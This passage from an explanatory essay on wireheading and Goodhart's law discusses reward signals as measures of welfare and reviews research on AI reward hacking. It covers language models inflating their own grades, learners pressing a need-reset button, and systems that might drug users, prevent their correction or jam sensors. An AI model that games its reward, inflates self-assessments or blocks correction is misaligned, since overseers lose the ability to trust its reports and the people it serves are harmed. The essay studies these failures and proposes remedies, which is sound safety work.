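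Even such a weak signal can make lying more expensive than honesty. If people are fined £12 whenever their report and the guess disagree, an honest person pays 40% of the time, or £4.80 on average, and a liar pays 60% of the time, or £7.20. If lying saves £2 in contributions, the liar ends up 40p worse off on average. The organisers can also refund £4.80 to everyone, so that honest people lose nothing on average. The experiment used a different payment rule, and participants mostly reported their true values.

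Participants had little to gain by distorting their scans. A stronger signal didn't earn anyone more money, so stimulating the reward system would have been pointless. They could gain only by imitating the brain activity of someone with a low value and then reporting a low value too. To do that, they would have had to control a pattern they couldn't see, and they would have saved only a small amount. If a government used the same method to divide the cost of a railway, some taxpayers would pay to learn how to fool the scanner.

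The experimenters could also check every guess, because they had chosen the values themselves. Nobody can check a guess about how well a person's life is going that way.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. People now call this Goodhart's law and usually take it to mean that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

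The table below uses made-up numbers for a woman's free evening to show how this could happen to a reward signal. The last row assumes that the current makes her want more current, gives her little pleasure and keeps her from doing anything else.

| Evening | Reward signal | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television alone | 2 | 3 |
| Going for a walk | 4 | 4 |
| Playing the piano | 6 | 6 |
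| Having dinner with friends | 9 | 8 |
| Stimulating her reward system | 40 | 0 |

Across the four ordinary evenings, the correlation between signal and benefit is 0.99. Someone who chose the evening with the strongest signal would pick dinner, which is also the best for her. Once the stimulator is available, she would pick it by the same rule, although it is the one evening that does her no good. The correlation across all five evenings is −0.66. Research that found the signal reliable would have been accurate about the evenings it covered, but would not have included one with an electrode.

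A hedonist would put a much larger number in the last row if the current gave her intense pleasure. The example works against every theory only if the signal rose without a matching rise in pleasure, as may have happened with Portenoy's patient.

Goodhart's law can apply without an electrode or a clever machine. If a care home's funding rose with its residents' dopamine readings, visits from grandchildren might raise the readings a little, but amphetamine would probably raise them far more. A manager could end up drugging the residents without any ill intent, just by trying various changes and keeping the ones that raise the readings.

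### Machines that maximise happiness or satisfaction

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that an extremely intelligent machine given the goal of making people happy might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The machine would meet the goal as its programmers had defined it, but by a method they had failed to rule out.

Whether this would be a disaster depends partly on what the programmers meant by "happy". If the machine maximised a dopamine reading, people might spend their lives craving electrical stimulation they didn't enjoy. If it gave them more lasting pleasure than they could get any other way, most hedonists would have to say it had succeeded.

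Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose a less crude approach in "The Era of Experience", a chapter from an MIT Press book (Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*). They want AI systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, with rewards based on things a computer can measure, such as exam results, health, profit, or pleasure and pain. If a user asked to get fitter, a neural network might combine her heart rate, sleep and step count into a single reward. She would also report how satisfied she was, and the system would adjust the combination to raise her satisfaction.

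Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that a sufficiently capable system could raise these numbers in terrible ways. It could force the user to exercise, drug her to make her sleep longer, or attach her step counter to a paint shaker. He quotes Silver as saying that a system with feedback about people's distress would change its behaviour when it began to cause harm. Byrnes replies that adjusting the mixture does not help if every available mixture leads to dangerous behaviour. A system that could foresee the user's correction might also prevent it.

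In an ordinary fitness app, feedback would probably deal with the paint shaker, because the user would notice that her step counter was missing. Byrnes accepts that programmers can correct today's systems by trial and error. His objection concerns much more capable systems. His examples support it but don't prove that no mixture would be safe.

Satisfaction is a risky target even for a system that cannot force anyone to do anything. In the happiness equation of Rutledge and colleagues, with the weights used earlier, an almost certain £10 adds about 5 to someone's happiness. If a system first convinces her that she has only a 10% chance of getting the money, the expected value is 1 and the surprise is 9, so the same £10 adds 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 9.5. A system that learned from her ratings would be rewarded for keeping her expectations low, although she would get no more money.

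### Preferences as the target

A machine might instead aim to give people what they prefer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are not basic enough for this. People construct them from their reasons and values, and may have no settled way of weighing one value against another. A shopper can usually trade price against quality, but a man choosing between his career and caring for his mother may be unable to measure both on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore accept a single reward score for narrow jobs, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, but not for an assistant that helps someone throughout her life.

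Preferences also change, and a machine could change them. If a system is designed to satisfy whatever its user currently wants, changing her desires might be easier than fulfilling them, as with the billionaire's complacency pill. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that using her informed preferences doesn't help when these also change, whether through drift, a deliberate change of values or an addictive environment. A system could try to combine the preferences she has at different times, but it would need a way to weight them.

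Their alternative is to hold an AI system to the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant. This could block many shortcuts to a higher score, because a good assistant doesn't manipulate people into being easier to please. But it doesn't measure well-being, and people still have to agree on the standards. Synofzik and Denys were doctors, a familiar role, yet it is still debatable whether they should have refused their patients' requests.

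### Language models that grade themselves

Some artificial learners have raised their own reward in experiments without doing the task. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and had one of three conditions:

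- An outside check of the answer determined the reward.
- The model also graded its own answer, but the outside check still determined the reward.
- The model's own grade was its reward.

The third condition encourages high grades. If a top grade always earns 1 and honest grades average at most 0.2, giving the top grade earns at least 0.8 more per round. On the summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. With an outside check, its accuracy was about 0.20.

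Africa and Ting measured grade inflation by subtracting average accuracy from average grade. On the summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the grade had no effect, so more than half of it was present without any incentive. On the film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward and close to zero or negative when it was not.

In the third condition, a better summary earned no extra reward, so training did little to improve the summaries. In arithmetic, Mistral still reached an accuracy of 0.75 while inflating its grades. These results therefore don't show that the models preferred cheating to doing the task.

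### A capped reward with a button

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave artificial learners both a reason to do a task and a way to raise their reward directly. In a simple computer game, a learner had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 moves. It earned a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal, and the reward was higher the faster it got there.

It also had three artificial needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5, and the drive was the sum of their squares, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, any fall in the drive earned a reward. These rewards can never add up to more than the starting drive, so relieving needs earned at most 0.75 in a game.

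Some learners had a button that reset all three needs to zero. Across four versions of the training, 71 of the 80 learners without the button mastered the game, compared with 2 of the 80 who had it. In a second game, all 20 learners without the button succeeded, and none of those with it did.

The learners with the button did badly even by the measure they were supposed to maximise. They earned about 0.7 per game, but pressing once or twice and then going to the goal would have earned at least 1.46. Their behaviour stayed close to random. They pressed the button on 6% to 27% of moves, depending on the version, compared with 14% for purely random play.

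Metoyer suggested an explanation but did not test it. Near-random play kept the needs low and collected 93–96% of the maximum reward for relieving them. The learner then had little more to gain by relieving its needs, and it reached the goal too rarely for the reward for reaching it to stand out.

One set of runs compared different rewards and charged some learners for each press:

| Reward | Learners that mastered the game |
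|---|---|
| Goal only | 11 of 20 |
| Goal and needs, no button | 20 of 20 |
| Goal and needs, free button | 1 of 20 |
| Goal and needs, each press costs 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| Goal and needs, each press costs 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| Goal and needs, each press costs 1 | 20 of 20 |

The artificial needs helped the learner a great deal until it could satisfy them with a button, after which it did worse than with no needs at all. A small penalty of 0.1 was surprisingly successful, since Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 of 20 would succeed with it.

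Learners can also exploit a reward without tampering with it. When the needs grew quickly, 18 of 20 learners without a button repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again. This was a poor strategy because it relieved one need while the other two stayed high. The habit did not persist in the second game, so it may depend heavily on the details of the task.

### How far people resemble these learners

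Metoyer makes no claim about evolved rewards, and neither experiment measured anyone's welfare. In both experiments, the experimenters set the task and decided what counted as success. No one else has decided what counts as a person's good in this way, which is partly why people argue about it.

The button also removed the artificial needs completely. Stimulation doesn't remove a rat's need for food, so the rat can starve while it presses a lever. Weighing the rat would show the problem even if measuring its reward signal did not.

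People can also foresee what a shortcut would do to them, and Byrnes points out that many avoid addictive drugs for this reason. Some people with an addiction change what they find rewarding. A drinker may take disulfiram, which makes alcohol unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids. De Font-Reaulx notes that people regard compulsive scrolling through bad news as a problem and can resist it on reflection. Metoyer's learners had no such values to protect when they first came across the button.

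The comparison holds better for someone who, like Portenoy's patient, already has free and constant access to a shortcut. It also supports a narrower conclusion, that ordinary learning from reward can be enough to make a measure useless, even if the learner doesn't understand the measure or intend to cheat.

### Capping the score and charging for shortcuts

A cap limits how much anyone can gain from a shortcut. If the woman's evenings could score no more than 9, stimulation would tie with dinner, and she might still choose stimulation because it takes less effort than cooking. Metoyer's learners did worse, since they failed the task even though completing it would have earned more than the button could. A cap also hides differences, because an evening much better than dinner would still score 9.

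A cap works better when combined with a charge. Without the cap, the charge for stimulation would have to exceed 31 for dinner to score higher. With the cap, any charge would be enough in principle, but Metoyer's results suggest it shouldn't be set too low, since 0.01 per press hardly helped.

Knowing what to penalise is harder. Metoyer knew that the button was the shortcut, but a measure of human reward would also rise in response to sweeteners, flattery and many things not yet invented. Some of these do people good in moderation.

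### Combining several measures

Another remedy is to use several measures, so that a high score on one cannot hide a failure on the others. Whether this works depends on how they are combined. Here are the woman's last two options, with added scores for company and health:

| Evening | Signal | Company | Health | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having dinner with friends | 9 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
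| Stimulating her reward system | 40 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 0 |

Averaging the scores still ranks stimulation above dinner, because its enormous signal outweighs its low scores elsewhere. Comparing their lowest scores ranks dinner higher. But that rule would also give the fasting nun a low score, even though her life may be excellent, so it is safer to use for detecting trouble than for ranking lives.

Designers of recommendation systems already look beyond clicks. Xu, Badam and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* that surveys asking people to rate what they watched or read can add information that engagement data lacks. Extra measures are most useful when the same trick can't raise all of them. Brain stimulation that made someone cheerful might make her smile more and raise both her reward signal and her satisfaction rating, but it wouldn't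 make her friends visit. An objective list theorist would want a record of those visits anyway.

### Barring action on the signal

Designers could also prevent a system from influencing its own measure. Africa and Ting did this by letting the models grade themselves but basing the reward on an outside check. This removed most of the grade inflation in arithmetic and film reviews, but much remained in the summaries. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might still inflate their grades to influence other decisions, such as whether a company releases them.

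This remedy needs an outside check that is better than the measure it replaces. Human welfare has no known correct answers to check against, as arithmetic does.

A complete ban on acting on people's reward systems would also go too far, because it would deprive Parkinson's patients of L-DOPA and some people with depression of deep brain stimulation. A narrower rule would allow these treatments but exclude any reward readings taken under their influence. Doctors would then have to judge the treatments by asking patients and their families, and by seeing how the patients lived.

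### Treating reward as evidence about value

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes building machines that treat reward as evidence of what is valuable, which is how De Font-Reaulx believes human minds treat it. Such a machine starts with several hypotheses about what is valuable and uses rewards to learn which is right. It then aims at what is valuable rather than at reward itself.

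Everitt and Hutter use the example of a chess program that prefers to lose, but their numbers also fit a machine that looks after an elderly man. The machine gives a probability of 2/3 to isolation being bad for him and 1/3 to it being good for him. Isolation has a value of −1 if it is bad for him and 1 if it is good, while company has a value of 0 in both cases.

Suppose the machine can jam its sensor so that it always reads 1. If the machine isolates the man and jams the sensor, the reading will seem to prove that isolation is good for him. This plan therefore has an expected value of 1, which is higher than that of keeping him company. The machine would be arranging its evidence to support the hypothesis that is easiest to satisfy.

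Everitt and Hutter would allow the machine to take only actions after which it expects the readings that its hypotheses predict. Isolation should produce a reading of 1 with probability 1/3, but jamming the sensor makes that reading certain, so the rule excludes the plan. Isolation with a working sensor is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the machine keeps the man company. They compare the rule to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to open the fridge shouldn't change what you believe is inside, although seeing milk should. Jamming the sensor is like opening the fridge with a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

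They tested the idea in a small simulation with 20 possible states. An ordinary reward-seeking program always chose a state in which its sensor was stuck on the highest reading. Under most settings, a program that followed the rule could choose only states with a working sensor. The proof covers only a machine that acts once, and the designers need a suitable list of hypotheses and some situations in which they know that the sensor is working. The rule also doesn't stop anyone else from jamming the sensor.

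Everitt and Hutter say that an ordinary reward-seeking program would enter Nozick's experience machine, while one that aimed at the state of the world would not. Whether their rule permits brain stimulation depends largely on whether the man's brain counts as part of the sensor or part of the world. If friendship is what matters and his reward signal only indicates it, stimulating his brain is tampering. But if pleasure is what matters, a current that really pleases him improves the world and leaves the sensor accurate, so the rule could permit it. The designers would have to decide this when they wrote the list of hypotheses, before the machine received any reward.
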